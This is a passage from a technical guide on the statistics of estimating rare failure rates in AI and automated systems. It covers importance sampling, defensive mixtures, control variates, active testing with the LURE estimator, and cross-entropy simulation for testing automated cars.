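This protection usually requires few extra tests. In the two-group example, replacing a tenth of the half-and-half tests with draws from normal use raises the number of tests needed for a 10% relative error from 38,700 to about 39,100. If a tester had put 99.9% of the tests on unusual inputs, the same change would cut the number from 9.6 million to 107,000. The mixture is a poor choice only when the proposal is already close to ideal, because the draws from normal use then add variance.

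Hesterberg introduced the method in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (1995) and generally sets a between 0.1 and 0.5. He recommends a small share of tests from normal use when the only aim is to estimate a small probability accurately, and a large share when the proposal is doubtful or the same tests must measure several things. Drawing exactly a × n tests from normal use is also better than choosing each test's source at random. Either way, the tester should calculate every weight with the mixture formula, whichever source the test came from.

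A mixture can also contain a separate proposal for each known way of failing. Hesterberg simulated an electricity company that would run out of oil in about 3 winters in 1,000. He first drew half the simulations from normal conditions and half from a single skewed proposal, which cut the variance of the estimated shortage probability by a factor of about 12 compared with naive Monte Carlo. When he replaced the single proposal with seven, one for each combination of the three winter months that could cause a shortage, the factor rose to 55.

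### Self-normalised estimates

Sometimes the tester knows p(x) only up to a constant. Suppose the target distribution is the output of a prompt generator after a filter has removed malformed prompts. The probability of a prompt is then the generator's probability divided by the share of prompts that pass the filter. If the tester doesn't know that share, every weight is wrong by the same unknown factor. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n cancels the factor:

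self-normalised estimate = Σ w(x) × f(x) / Σ w(x)

The unknown constant can also be in the proposal. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) multiply a model's probability for each text by a factor that depends on a score, such as how hard the text is to read. They can't calculate the total they need to divide by to make the new probabilities add up to 1, so they estimate it from the samples.

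Because the denominator is now random, the estimate has a small bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the two-group example with 38,700 tests split at random, the bias is about 0.005% of mu, and the variance is less than 1% higher than that of the plain estimate.

The self-normalised estimate has a more serious limitation when the proposal is very good. Its denominator includes the weights of passing tests, so q(x) must be above zero wherever p(x) is, even for inputs that never fail. If a proposal produced only failures, the numerator and denominator would be equal and the estimate would always be 1. The best proposal for this estimate draws half its tests from failures and half from passes. Even then, the relative error is about 2/√n, so a 10% relative error takes at least 400 tests.

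Hesterberg estimated a 1% probability for a normally distributed variable from samples of 40 draws, with a proposal centered on the edge of the rare region. The plain estimate had a mean squared error about 36 times smaller than naive Monte Carlo, but the self-normalised estimate did worse than naive Monte Carlo. When he drew a tenth of the sample from the target distribution, the error was about 33 times smaller than naive Monte Carlo for the plain estimate and 10 times smaller for the self-normalised one. He recommends the plain estimate for small probabilities. A tester who has to self-normalise because of an unknown constant should use a defensive mixture if they can draw from the target.

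### Control variates

A control variate is a quantity that varies with the result and whose average the tester already knows. Suppose a cheap model gives each input a predicted failure score g(x), and the tester has calculated its average G over the whole target distribution. The tester can then estimate only the difference between results and predictions, and add the known average back:

estimate = b × G + (1/n) × Σ w(x) × ( f(x) − b × g(x) )

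The estimate is unbiased for any fixed b, even if the predictions are bad, as long as q(x) is also above zero wherever g(x) isn't zero. Under naive Monte Carlo, the best b multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predictions and results, so a correlation of 0.9 cuts the variance about fivefold.

Correlations that high are hard to reach when failures are rare. In the two-group example, a judge that catches every failure but also flags 1 in 1,000 of the results that pass has a correlation of just 0.3 with the true results, because only about 1 in 11 of its flags is a real failure. Using that judge as a control variate cuts the variance by 9%. Using the group label as a control variate cuts the variance by 1%, while using it to skew the tests cuts the variance 26-fold. Glasserman, Heidelberger and Shahabuddin found the same pattern when estimating the chance of large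 losses on an investment portfolio. A quick-to-compute approximation of the loss reduced the variance far more when used for importance sampling or stratification than as a control variate, especially for very small probabilities.

A tester with a predictor that is easy to run should therefore first use it to choose the tests. A control variate is worth adding when the predictor is accurate and its average is easy to calculate, or when someone has already chosen the tests. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) combines the two approaches for evaluations in which an automatic rater scores every answer and people label a few. The best number of human labels for a group is proportional to the group's share of use times the standard deviation of the difference between human labels and scaled automatic scores. A group with many failures needs few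 human labels if the rater predicts those failures well.

Control variates can also help a tester who has several candidate proposals and doesn't know which is best. The tester draws tests from a mixture of them all and uses each proposal's probability divided by the mixture's as a control variate, since the average of that ratio is exactly 1. With the best coefficients, the variance is no larger than if the tester had used only the tests drawn from the best proposal, which would be a fifth of the tests with five proposals in equal shares. In *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, He and Owen (2014) note that equal shares give the best worst-case guarantee but are too cautious when there are many proposals, and they give a way to optimize the shares.

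## A pool of unlabelled inputs: choosing which ones to label

Suppose a hospital has a log of 50,000 questions that patients asked an AI medical assistant, and its doctors have time to judge 500 of the answers. Active testing gives each question its own chance of selection, whereas stratified sampling skews the tests between groups, and the tester can revise those chances after each label. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues gave the method its present form in *Active Testing* (2021).

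The pool contains N inputs, and the tester can afford to label M of them. Each label gives a loss, a number for how badly the system did on that input. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the average loss over the pool is the pool's failure rate. The procedure is the same for other losses:

1. Train a surrogate, a cheap model that gives a probability for each possible correct answer to an input.
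2. For every unlabelled input, use those probabilities to calculate the tested system's expected loss.
3. Divide each expected loss by the total, so that the results add up to 1. These are the selection probabilities.
4. Draw one input at random with these probabilities, and record the probability it had.
5. Label the input and calculate its true loss.
6. Remove the input from the pool, retrain the surrogate with the new label if that is affordable, and go back to step 2.
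7. After M labels, calculate a weighted average of the losses.

If some inputs count more than others, as with Pinterest's views, the tester multiplies each loss by N × p(x) and proceeds in the same way.

### Why the plain average is too high

The procedure favors inputs on which the system probably does badly, so the labeled inputs are harder than the rest of the pool and their average loss is too high. Kossen and colleagues confirmed this by selecting images in proportion to a model's uncertainty and taking the plain average. The size of the error also depends on the system, so the plain average isn't a fair way to compare two systems.

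For example, a system that fails only on input D in a pool of four inputs, A to D, has a true failure rate of 25%. The tester labels two of the inputs, using the surrogate to set the selection probabilities at 10% for A, 10% for B, 20% for C and 60% for D. The plain average is 50% when D is one of the two, which happens 88% of the time, and 0% otherwise. Over many repetitions, it comes to 44% instead of the true 25%.

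The importance-sampling formula from the previous section doesn't fix this, because it assumes that every draw comes from the same distribution. Here each labeled input leaves the pool, so only three inputs remain for the second draw.

### The LURE weight

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, solved this problem with the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE:

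estimate = (1/M) × Σ v_m × (loss of the m-th labeled input)

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × ( 1/((N − m + 1) × q(i_m)) − 1 )

Here i_m is the m-th input drawn, and q(i_m) is the probability it had at that draw.

Just before draw m, N − m + 1 inputs remain, and a uniformly random draw would give each a probability of 1/(N − m + 1). The fraction 1/((N − m + 1) × q(i_m)) is therefore an ordinary importance weight. Subtracting 1 gives the correction, which is zero for an input that was as likely to be chosen as under uniform selection. The factor (N − M)/(N − m) shrinks the correction for earlier draws and leaves it unchanged for the last. As M approaches N, the weights all approach 1, because there is nothing to correct when the whole pool is labelled.

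The formula comes from a simple observation. After m − 1 labels, the tester knows those losses exactly and only has to estimate the total for the remaining inputs. The next loss divided by its selection probability does that without bias, so

a_m = ( sum of the losses already known + loss of the m-th input / q(i_m) ) / N

is an unbiased estimate of the pool's average loss for every m. The plain average of the a_m is also unbiased, but it gives early labels too much influence, because each one appears again in every later a_m. LURE gives each a_m a weight of N(N − M)/((N − m)(N − m + 1)) instead. This grows with m, and makes v_m equal 1 on average at every position.

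With four inputs and two labels, v₁ = 1 + (2/3) × (1/(4q) − 1) and v₂ = 1/(3q). If D is labelled first, its weight is 1 + (2/3) × (1/2.4 − 1) = 0.611, and the estimate is 0.611/2, or 30.6%. The table gives every case.

| Position of D | Chance | Weight of D | LURE estimate | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60.0% | 0.61 | 30.6% | 50% |
| Second, after A or B | 13.3% | 0.50 | 25.0% | 50% |
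| Second, after C | 15.0% | 0.44 | 22.2% | 50% |
| Not in the sample | 11.7% | none | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all cases | | | 25.0% | 44.2% |

LURE's standard error is 9.6 percentage points here. Labelling two inputs uniformly at random would also give 25% on average, but with a standard error of 25 points.

The support condition has to hold at every draw, so every remaining input needs some chance of selection. Always labeling the input with the highest expected loss breaks this condition, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest sometimes drawing at random and otherwise following the preferred rule.

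### Turning predictions into selection probabilities

If the tester knew every true loss and selected each input with probability proportional to its loss, a single label would give the exact answer. This is the ideal proposal from the previous section applied to a pool. Kossen and colleagues replace the unknown loss with its average under the surrogate, which assigns probability π(y|x) to y being the correct answer to x.

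When the system predicts a number f(x), the usual loss is the squared error, (f(x) − y)². Let ȳ be the surrogate's average prediction. Then f(x) − y = (f(x) − ȳ) + (ȳ − y). Squaring this and averaging over y removes the cross term, because ȳ − y averages zero:

expected loss = (f(x) − ȳ)² + variance of y under the surrogate

The first term is large when the system's and the surrogate's predictions disagree, and the second is large when the surrogate's prediction is uncertain. That uncertainty includes random noise in the answers as well as the effect of the surrogate's limited training data. Many rules in active learning, which selects inputs for training, avoid noisy inputs because more data can't make them predictable, but a tester can't avoid these inputs because their losses are part of the average.

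A classifier gives a probability f(y|x) to each possible class. Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class, so

expected loss = −Σ π(y|x) × log f(y|x)

This is large when the surrogate thinks an answer is likely and the system has almost ruled it out.

If the tester only cares whether the system's top answer, y*, is right, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one:

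expected loss = 1 − π(y*|x)

This is the surrogate's probability that the system is wrong, so the rule for estimating a failure rate is to select inputs in proportion to that probability.

That rule works badly for rare failures, even with an excellent surrogate. Suppose the surrogate's failure probabilities r(x) are exactly right on average, meaning that of all the inputs it gives a probability of 1%, 1% fail. Selecting in proportion to r(x) gives each input a weight of mu/r(x). Under the variance formula, the average squared result is then

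Σ p(x)² × r(x) / q(x) = Σ p(x) × mu = mu

which is the same as for naive Monte Carlo. In a large pool, the tester gains nothing unless the surrogate can rule out failure completely on some inputs. In the two-group example, this rule spends 99% of the labels on unusual inputs, a split that needs nearly a million tests.

The variance depends on the average *squared* loss divided by the selection probability, so the best rule selects inputs in proportion to the square root of the average squared loss. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule. For failures scored 0 or 1, the selection probability is proportional to √r(x), which is the square-root rule for groups applied to single inputs. In the two-group example, this brings the number of tests needed back to about 38,700. Drawing a fifth of the labels at random also helps, reducing the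 number needed under the original rule to about 59,000.

### Why the surrogate should differ from the tested system

The easiest surrogate to obtain is the tested system itself, but its predictions always match the answers being tested. The first term of the squared-error rule therefore becomes zero, and the cross-entropy rule becomes the system's own uncertainty. Inputs that the system gets wrong with confidence then appear to be the safest in the pool.

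Suppose a classifier chooses between two answers and gives one of them a probability of 99.9%. By its own probabilities, its expected cross-entropy loss is 0.008. If a second model gives the same answer a probability of only 70%, the classifier's expected loss by the second model's probabilities is 2.07, about 260 times higher. The input's chance of being selected, relative to the other inputs, rises by the same factor.

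Kossen and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network that they trained on only 250 pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. They labeled up to 1,000 pictures from a pool of 5,000. When they selected pictures by the network's own uncertainty, the estimates were worse than with random selection. The best surrogate was a random forest, a simple model that averages many decision trees. It took less computation to train than the network and made different mistakes.

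The result was different for a network designed to report its uncertainty well, tested on handwritten digits. Choosing inputs by the network's own uncertainty worked better than choosing them at random, and using the random forest instead didn't improve on it. A separate surrogate is therefore most useful when the tester has little reason to trust the system's confidence.

For larger networks, they trained an ensemble, a group of similar networks with different random starting points, and averaged its predictions. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a network's own uncertainty underestimated the loss on some images by several orders of magnitude. The ensemble caught most of these confident mistakes. In a related test, five copies of ResNet-18 made a better surrogate than one larger network, so variety among the networks seemed to help more than size.

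Retraining the surrogate after each label helped most when there was little training data. When there was plenty, training it only once was good enough.

### How many labels active testing has saved

An earlier method, from *Active Risk Estimation* (Sawade and colleagues, 2010), draws inputs in proportion to the square root of the expected value of (loss − R)², where R is the overall average loss. It predicts both the loss and R from the tested system alone, without a surrogate. The rule includes R because the estimate is a self-normalised ratio, which barely changes when an input with a loss close to the average is added.

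Sawade and colleagues also left labeled inputs in the pool, so their method could select the same input repeatedly. When Kossen and colleagues compared it with active testing on a pool of 45 inputs, it made almost ten times as many draws as there were inputs. Active testing was more accurate in that comparison, though the difference should shrink in a large pool, where repeats are less common.

In their main experiments, Kossen and colleagues trained networks on full-sized image datasets and estimated the average cross-entropy loss on pools of 1,000 images. For the same precision, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and about half as many on CIFAR-100. The reduction was similar when they estimated accuracy on CIFAR-10. But these networks misclassified roughly 6% to 22% of images, so the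 experiments provide little evidence about failures that occur once in 10,000 uses.

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes too much computation when the surrogate is a large language model. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues avoided training in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) by putting a few labeled examples into the surrogate's prompt and never updating the surrogate. They tested versions of Llama 2 on four tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or whether a sentence is hate speech. With up to 400 labels, the squared error was typically 32% lower than with random selection, which would need about 50% more labels to match that.

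A surrogate with 7 billion parameters was good enough to test a model ten times its size. Berrada and colleagues could select inputs using only the surrogate's uncertainty, so the tester needs to run the tested model only on the M selected inputs, which saves runs as well as labels. On MMLU, a harder set of multiple-choice questions, active testing was usually still better than random selection but lost its advantage in the hardest case.

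Active testing clearly failed on the film reviews when the largest model served as its own surrogate, because some labels in the dataset were wrong. When a model is rightly confident and the label is wrong, the loss is very large, and the very small chance of selection makes the weight large too. Berrada and colleagues checked the 45 reviews with the highest losses and found that 75% had the wrong label. After they removed 136 high-loss reviews, about two thirds of them mislabelled, active testing worked again. A weaker surrogate had worked even with the wrong labels, because it was less confident about those reviews. A tester who sees one label dominate the estimate should have someone check that label before believing the result.

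Those tasks all have one-word answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, studied models that reason in free text before answering. They adapted LURE to this setting and found that it did no better than random selection on any of four benchmarks.

They first suspected the uncertainty measure, which averaged the surrogate's uncertainty across tokens. A model that can phrase the same answer in many ways scores as uncertain on this measure. They replaced it with semantic entropy, which groups ten sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. LURE still failed, so they blamed the weights. The small surrogate was often confident about questions that the tested model found hard, and those questions had large weights whenever they were chosen.

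Their alternative is stratified sampling, with the questions sorted into five groups by semantic entropy. A group of N_h questions gets a number of labels proportional to

N_h × ( √(s × (1 − s)) + 0.75 )

where s is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. With 70 labels, the mean squared error was up to 28% lower than with random selection, and on average the method reached the same precision with 22.9% fewer labels.

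The square root in this formula is never more than 0.5, so no question is more than 1.67 times as likely to be selected as any other. Such a mild skew prevents very large weights but limits how much labelling it can save. It suits benchmarks where models often fail, but it couldn't produce anything close to the 26-fold reduction in the two-group example.

### Using the predictions in the estimate as well

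LURE uses the surrogate only to choose inputs. Several other methods also use the surrogate's predictions in the estimate, because these are easy to compute for the whole pool.

Active surrogate estimators, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2022, go furthest. They use the labels to improve the surrogate and then average its expected losses over all N inputs:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ (expected loss of x under the surrogate)

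The estimate contains no importance weights, so one unusual label can't dominate it, and the tester can always choose the most informative input instead of drawing at random. But any mistake the surrogate makes directly affects the estimate. If the surrogate predicts a near-zero chance of failure for every input, the estimate is close to zero. Berrada and colleagues found that this method was usually much less accurate than LURE with their fixed surrogates, although it did well in one hate-speech test.

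In prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, the tester labels inputs at random and uses the predicted loss, g(x), as a control variate with a coefficient of 1. This means the tester uses the labels to correct the average prediction.

Zrnic and Candès combined this correction with unequal selection in *Active Statistical Inference* (2024). The tester considers each input in turn and labels it with a probability h(x), which is higher where the prediction is more likely to be wrong. Each labeled difference, loss − g(x), is divided by h(x) before it enters the sum:

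estimate = (1/N) × [ Σ g(x) over the pool + Σ (loss − g(x)) / h(x) over the labeled inputs ]

In the sequential form of the method, inputs can arrive one at a time, whereas active testing chooses each input from everything left in the pool.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues applied the same idea to LURE. They use a second, stronger model to predict the loss on every input, and replace each true loss in the LURE formula with

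loss − λ × ( g(x) − average of g over the pool )

The number λ sets how much to rely on the predictions, and λ = 0 gives ordinary LURE. The method selects inputs where this remainder is likely to be large, which may not be where the loss itself is large.

They compared the methods on four datasets of numerical predictions and two of images, with 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions. Random selection beat LURE on both image datasets, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses badly. Their method beat both on all six datasets, except that with λ = 1 it only matched random selection on one of the image datasets. Active surrogate estimators were occasionally better with very few labels.

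The table shows which methods remain right on average when the predictions are wrong.

| Method | Unbiased with wrong predictions? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of selected inputs | No | |
| Active risk estimation | Nearly | The small bias of a self-normalised estimate shrinks with more labels |
| LURE | Yes | Every remaining input has a chance of selection |
| Stratified sampling | Yes | Every group gets at least one label |
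| Active surrogate estimators | No | |
| Prediction-powered inference | Yes | Random labels that played no part in training the predictor |
| Active statistical inference | Yes | Every input has a chance of selection |
| Prediction-powered active testing | Yes | As for LURE, with λ fixed in advance |

If the tester calculates λ from the same labels, the last method has a small bias that disappears as labels accumulate.

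For rare failures, adding predictions to the estimate usually helps much less than using them to choose inputs, as with the control variates in the previous section.

### When the surrogate is confident and wrong

An unbiased estimate can still vary too much to be useful. Suppose the system fails on A instead of D in the pool of four inputs, and the selection probabilities stay the same. LURE still gives 25% on average, but 71% of the time the tester never selects A and estimates zero. If the tester selects B first and A second, the estimate is 150%. The standard error is 42 percentage points, compared with 25 for random selection.

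The same thing can happen in a realistic pool. Suppose a million inputs contain 1,000 failures, a rate of 1 in 1,000. The surrogate flags 10,000 inputs as suspicious, and these contain 800 of the failures. The other 200 are scattered among the 990,000 inputs it classifies as safe. If the tester can label 2,000 inputs and puts nearly all the labels on the suspicious ones, the estimate will almost always be about 0.8 in 1,000, which is 20% too low.

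A floor on the selection probabilities prevents very large weights. Kossen and colleagues set the floor at 0.2 times the probability under random selection, which keeps the weights to about 5 at most. This has the same effect as the defensive mixtures in the previous section.

Suppose the tester draws a fifth of the 2,000 labels at random from the whole pool and the rest from the suspicious inputs. The 400 random labels will include at least one of the 200 hidden failures about 8% of the time. The other 92% of the time, the estimate is still about 20% too low. When a hidden failure does appear, its weight of 5 adds 5/2,000 to the estimate, making it more than three times the true rate.

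Overall, the relative error is 71%, the same as for 2,000 random labels. If the surrogate misses a share h of the failures and the tester draws a share a of the labels at random, the missed failures alone contribute about h/a times the variance of naive Monte Carlo. Here both shares are 20%, so the tester gains nothing over random labelling. If the surrogate missed 2% of the failures, the variance would be about a tenth of naive Monte Carlo's. If it still missed 20% but the tester drew only one label in 1,000 at random, the variance would be about 200 times naive Monte Carlo's.

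The floor therefore protects the tester from very large weights but doesn't find the hidden failures. Finding them takes either more random labels or a better surrogate, and class imbalance makes a better surrogate hard to train. When failures occur once in 1,000 inputs, 500 random labels contain no failures 61% of the time. In those cases, a surrogate trained on the labels has no examples of failure to learn from.

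Training the surrogate on failures from red teaming can help. The tester can't count these failures in the estimate, but the surrogate can learn from any data without biasing LURE. Using several different surrogates is also safer than using one, as long as they don't all miss the same failures.

A classifier for a rare class creates the same difficulty. Suppose the million inputs are social-media posts, the 1,000 failures are harmful posts, and the 10,000 suspicious inputs are the posts that a filter flagged. The filter missed 20% of the harmful posts. To measure this, the tester has to find some of the 200 missed posts among the 990,000 that the filter passed, and random labeling would find about one for every 5,000 posts labeled. Choosing posts by the filter's own score would mostly turn up harmful posts it had already caught, so the tester needs another signal, such as user complaints.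 The estimated share missed is also a ratio of two estimates, missed posts divided by all harmful posts, so it has a small bias even when both estimates are unbiased.

### How researchers compare the estimators

To compare methods, researchers take a fully labelled pool, run each method on it many times, and measure how far its estimates are from the known answer. Different ways of measuring this error can favour different methods.

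Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators*, examined two common measures: the root mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, and a significance test of whether a method's average estimate differs from the true value. Across ten datasets with three labeling budgets each, the two measures differed on whether active or random selection was better in 22 of 30 cases.

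Both measures can mislead. A method with a small, harmless bias and very little variance will fail the significance test, while a noisy method passes because the noise makes any bias hard to detect. On DBpedia, a text-classification dataset, the active method's error with 20 labels was 0.8 percentage points, against 2.2 for random selection, yet it failed the test by a wide margin. The root mean squared error can hide a harmful bias when there are few labels. On CIFAR-100, the active method's error with 20 labels was 8.9 points, against 9.8 for random selection. With 80 labels, the active method's error had fallen only to 7.4, while that of random selection had fallen to 5.0 because it is unbiased.

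Zhu and colleagues tested a Bayesian method that groups inputs and starts from prior guesses about each group's accuracy, along with their own adaptation of it. Both methods are biased, so the results don't apply to LURE. Under their proposed replacement, a method passes if its average over many runs falls within a chosen tolerance of the truth. This detects bias, but a very noisy unbiased method can pass if the researchers run it enough times. A tester who will run the method only once needs to know how far a single estimate is likely to be from the truth.

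For rare failures, the *median* squared error is a worse choice than either. Kossen et al., Berrada et al. and Ashouritaklimi et al. all use it for their main results. In the example with 200 hidden failures, active and random selection have almost the same mean squared error. But the typical active run is off by 20% and the typical random run by 50%, so active selection looks about six times better by median squared error. The median does not reflect the 8% of runs in which the estimate is more than three times too high.

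A similar problem affects the error estimate from a single run. Berrada and colleagues use the bootstrap, which resamples the weighted losses at random many times and takes the spread of the averages as the error estimate. Their nominal 95% intervals for LURE's squared error contained the true value 88% of the time, and about 94% in most cases with at least 100 labels. But resampling can't produce a failure that the sample doesn't contain. In 92% of runs in the example, the bootstrap would put the relative error at about 9% when it is 71%.

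## Driving simulators: fitting a proposal to dangerous conditions

A pool contains only recorded inputs, whereas a driving simulator can create dangerous situations on demand. Testers of automated cars became interested in skewed simulation because road testing takes so many miles. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the same calculation that gave the 3/n bound, showing with 95% confidence that the fleet's death rate is no higher would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate its death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8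 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

These figures also depend on the cars and how people use them staying the same throughout, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in a mailing-list exchange quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). A company that changes its software every few months can't simply add up the miles driven by different versions.

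### What a simulated test consists of

The target distribution is a statistical model of how other road users behave, usually fitted to recordings of real traffic. Each draw from it sets the conditions of one test, such as the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars, and the simulator runs the driving software in those conditions. The tester needs to know only what the car does, not how the software works.

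The tester also needs a safety score that measures how close each test came to a crash. A common choice is time to collision, which is the gap between two cars divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 meters behind another and gaining on it at 10 meters per second has a time to collision of two seconds. A test's score is the lowest value reached during the test, and the test counts as a failure if its score falls below a threshold.

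The score is useful because it distinguishes between tests that pass. If a million random tests contain no crashes, the tester can't use pass/fail results to choose which conditions to test next. The tester can use the scores instead, because a near miss at 0.5 seconds probably resembles a crash more than a test that never fell below ten seconds does.

### The cross-entropy method

The tester can't draw from the best proposal, p(x | failure), but can choose a family of distributions with adjustable parameters and look for the member closest to it. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed, measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

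Σ p(x | failure) × log( p(x | failure) / q(x) )

Only q depends on the parameters, so minimizing this is the same as maximizing the average of log q(x) over failures as they occur in normal use. The tester estimates that average from weighted samples. For many common families, including bell curves with a fixed spread, the solution sets the new proposal's mean to the weighted mean of the sampled failures.

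At the start there are no failures to average, so the method begins with an easier threshold and tightens it:

1. Draw N sets of conditions from the current proposal, run the simulator on each, and record the scores. In the first round, the proposal is usually the target distribution itself.
2. Keep the most dangerous share of the tests, typically between 1% and 20%. The score at the cut-off is this round's threshold. If the cut-off is already beyond the real failure threshold, use the real threshold instead.
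3. Give each kept test its importance weight, p(x)/q(x), using the proposal that produced it.
4. Refit the proposal's parameters to the weighted tests.
5. Repeat until the round's threshold reaches the real one and the parameters settle.
6. Draw fresh tests from the final proposal and calculate the importance-sampling estimate from those.

The fresh tests in step 6 keep the estimate unbiased, because the formula assumes that the tester fixed the proposal before drawing from it.

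### Two rounds on a bell curve

Suppose a single number, x, describes how aggressively another driver cuts in. In normal traffic, x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the tested car crashes whenever x is above 4. The true failure rate is 3.17 in 100,000, and estimating it with a 10% relative error takes about 3.2 million naive tests. The tester uses a bell curve with standard deviation 1 as the proposal, adjusts only its mean, and keeps the most dangerous 10% of each round. The figures below are averages, and a real run would vary around them.

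In the first round, the tester draws from the normal traffic distribution and keeps the most dangerous 10% of tests, which have x above 1.28. Target and proposal are the same, so every weight is 1. The mean of the kept tests, 1.76, becomes the mean of the new proposal.

In the second round, the most dangerous 10% of tests have x above 3.04. A test at 3.04 now gets more than five times the weight of a test at 4, because the new proposal over-samples conditions more heavily the more extreme they are. The weighted mean is 3.32. Without the weights, it would be 3.51 and would keep rising in later rounds, past 4 and towards increasingly unusual crashes.

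After the second round, the most dangerous 10% of tests would all be crashes, so the tester sets the threshold to 4. A third refit gives a mean of 4.23. About 59% of the tests drawn from this proposal crash, and reaching a 10% relative error takes 450 of these tests. If the tester uses 1,000 tests in each of the three rounds, the total is about 3,450, roughly 900 times fewer than naive Monte Carlo needs.

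### Lane changes and the 20,000-fold speed-up

Zhao and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to cars that cut in front of an automated one. They took 403,581 lane changes from a study of ordinary driving in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and used the roughly 174,000 in which the gap was closing. They described each one by the speed of the car cutting in, the size of the gap, and the time to collision. They used the recorded distribution for the speed and fitted formulas to the reciprocals of the other two variables, so that dangerous cases lie in the tails. For the proposal, they replaced both formulas with exponential distributions and adjusted their means separately for low, medium and high speeds. The tested car was a computer model with cruise control and an emergency brake based on a 2011 Volvo.

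They reported that each simulated mile replaced about 2,800 miles of ordinary driving when estimating the rate of conflicts (in which the car comes too close to the one cutting in), 11,700 for crashes, and 18,600 for injuries. The required precision was fairly loose, an 80% confidence interval with a half-width of 20%.

Much of this gain comes from skipping the driving between lane changes. In the recordings, a car traveled 7.64 miles per closing lane change, whereas a simulated conflict test covered about 0.045 miles. This difference accounts for a factor of about 170, and naive Monte Carlo would also gain it by simulating only lane changes. For conflicts, importance sampling reduced the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. Finding the proposal took another ten rounds of at least 100 lane changes, so the overall reduction was at most about fourfold. Conflicts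 occurred in roughly 1 in 145 of these lane changes, which is too common for the method to help much. Crashes occurred in about 1 in 150,000, so the lane changes used to find the proposal matter far less when estimating crash rates.

The best proposal also depended on the type of event. For conflicts, the search made small gaps more common and left the time to collision almost unchanged. For crashes, it changed the time to collision and left the gaps almost unchanged, because the emergency brake responds to time to collision. A tester would therefore gain little from using the conflict proposal to estimate the crash rate.

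An engineer can't learn much from these fitted parameters about which kind of driver causes the crashes. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2019) uses the same Michigan recordings but builds the proposal from eight types of driver, such as one who cuts in fast and close with little time to spare. Sarkar and Czarnecki search first for the most dangerous type and then adjust the details within it. They report a 33% speed-up over the cross-entropy method and a speed-up of around 10,000 times over naive Monte Carlo.

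### Testing a whole driving system

Lane changes are an easy case because each test involves only three numbers. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested complete driving systems, including one that steered from rendered camera images. The tested car shared a two-kilometer stretch of a California highway with five others. To model the other drivers, they trained several neural networks to imitate drivers in recorded traffic and fitted a bell curve to the differences between the networks. Each test drew 404 network weights from this curve and also randomized every car's starting position, angle and speed.

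Their proposal boxed in the tested car and made the cars behind it about 20% faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as naive Monte Carlo, which they report as its speed-up. They also report a speed-up of 10P to 300P over real driving, where P is the number of processors, but up to 30P of that comes from running the simulator faster than real time.

Seeing a larger number of dangerous events doesn't always improve the estimate, as the two-group example showed. The table gives the results for the system that steered without camera images, in events per million tests, with standard errors. The last column is the ratio of the two variances at 100,000 tests.

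| Threshold (seconds to collision) | Naive, 1.3 million tests | Naive, 100,000 tests | Cross-entropy, 100,000 tests | Variance reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.15 | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 31.6 | 66.1 ± 15 | 4.4 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1.5 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 | 0.9 |

The comparison leaves out the search, which took 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations, five times as many as the final estimate. With the search included, the method saves simulations only if it reduces the variance more than sixfold. The largest reduction that O'Kelly and colleagues found for this system in any setting was 16-fold, which would make the method about 2.7 times as efficient overall. Reusing the proposal would spread the search's simulations over several estimates. The search for the camera-based system was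 much smaller, with 20 rounds of 1,000 simulations before a final 50,000.

At three of the four thresholds, the cross-entropy estimate was below the estimate from 1.3 million naive tests. For the camera-based system, it was below the naive estimate at all four. The results at different thresholds come from the same simulations, so these aren't eight independent comparisons, and most of the differences are within the margin of error. But under-coverage would produce this pattern. The proposal's starting conditions varied only half as much as those in normal traffic, so the proposal may have rarely sampled some of the ways to crash.

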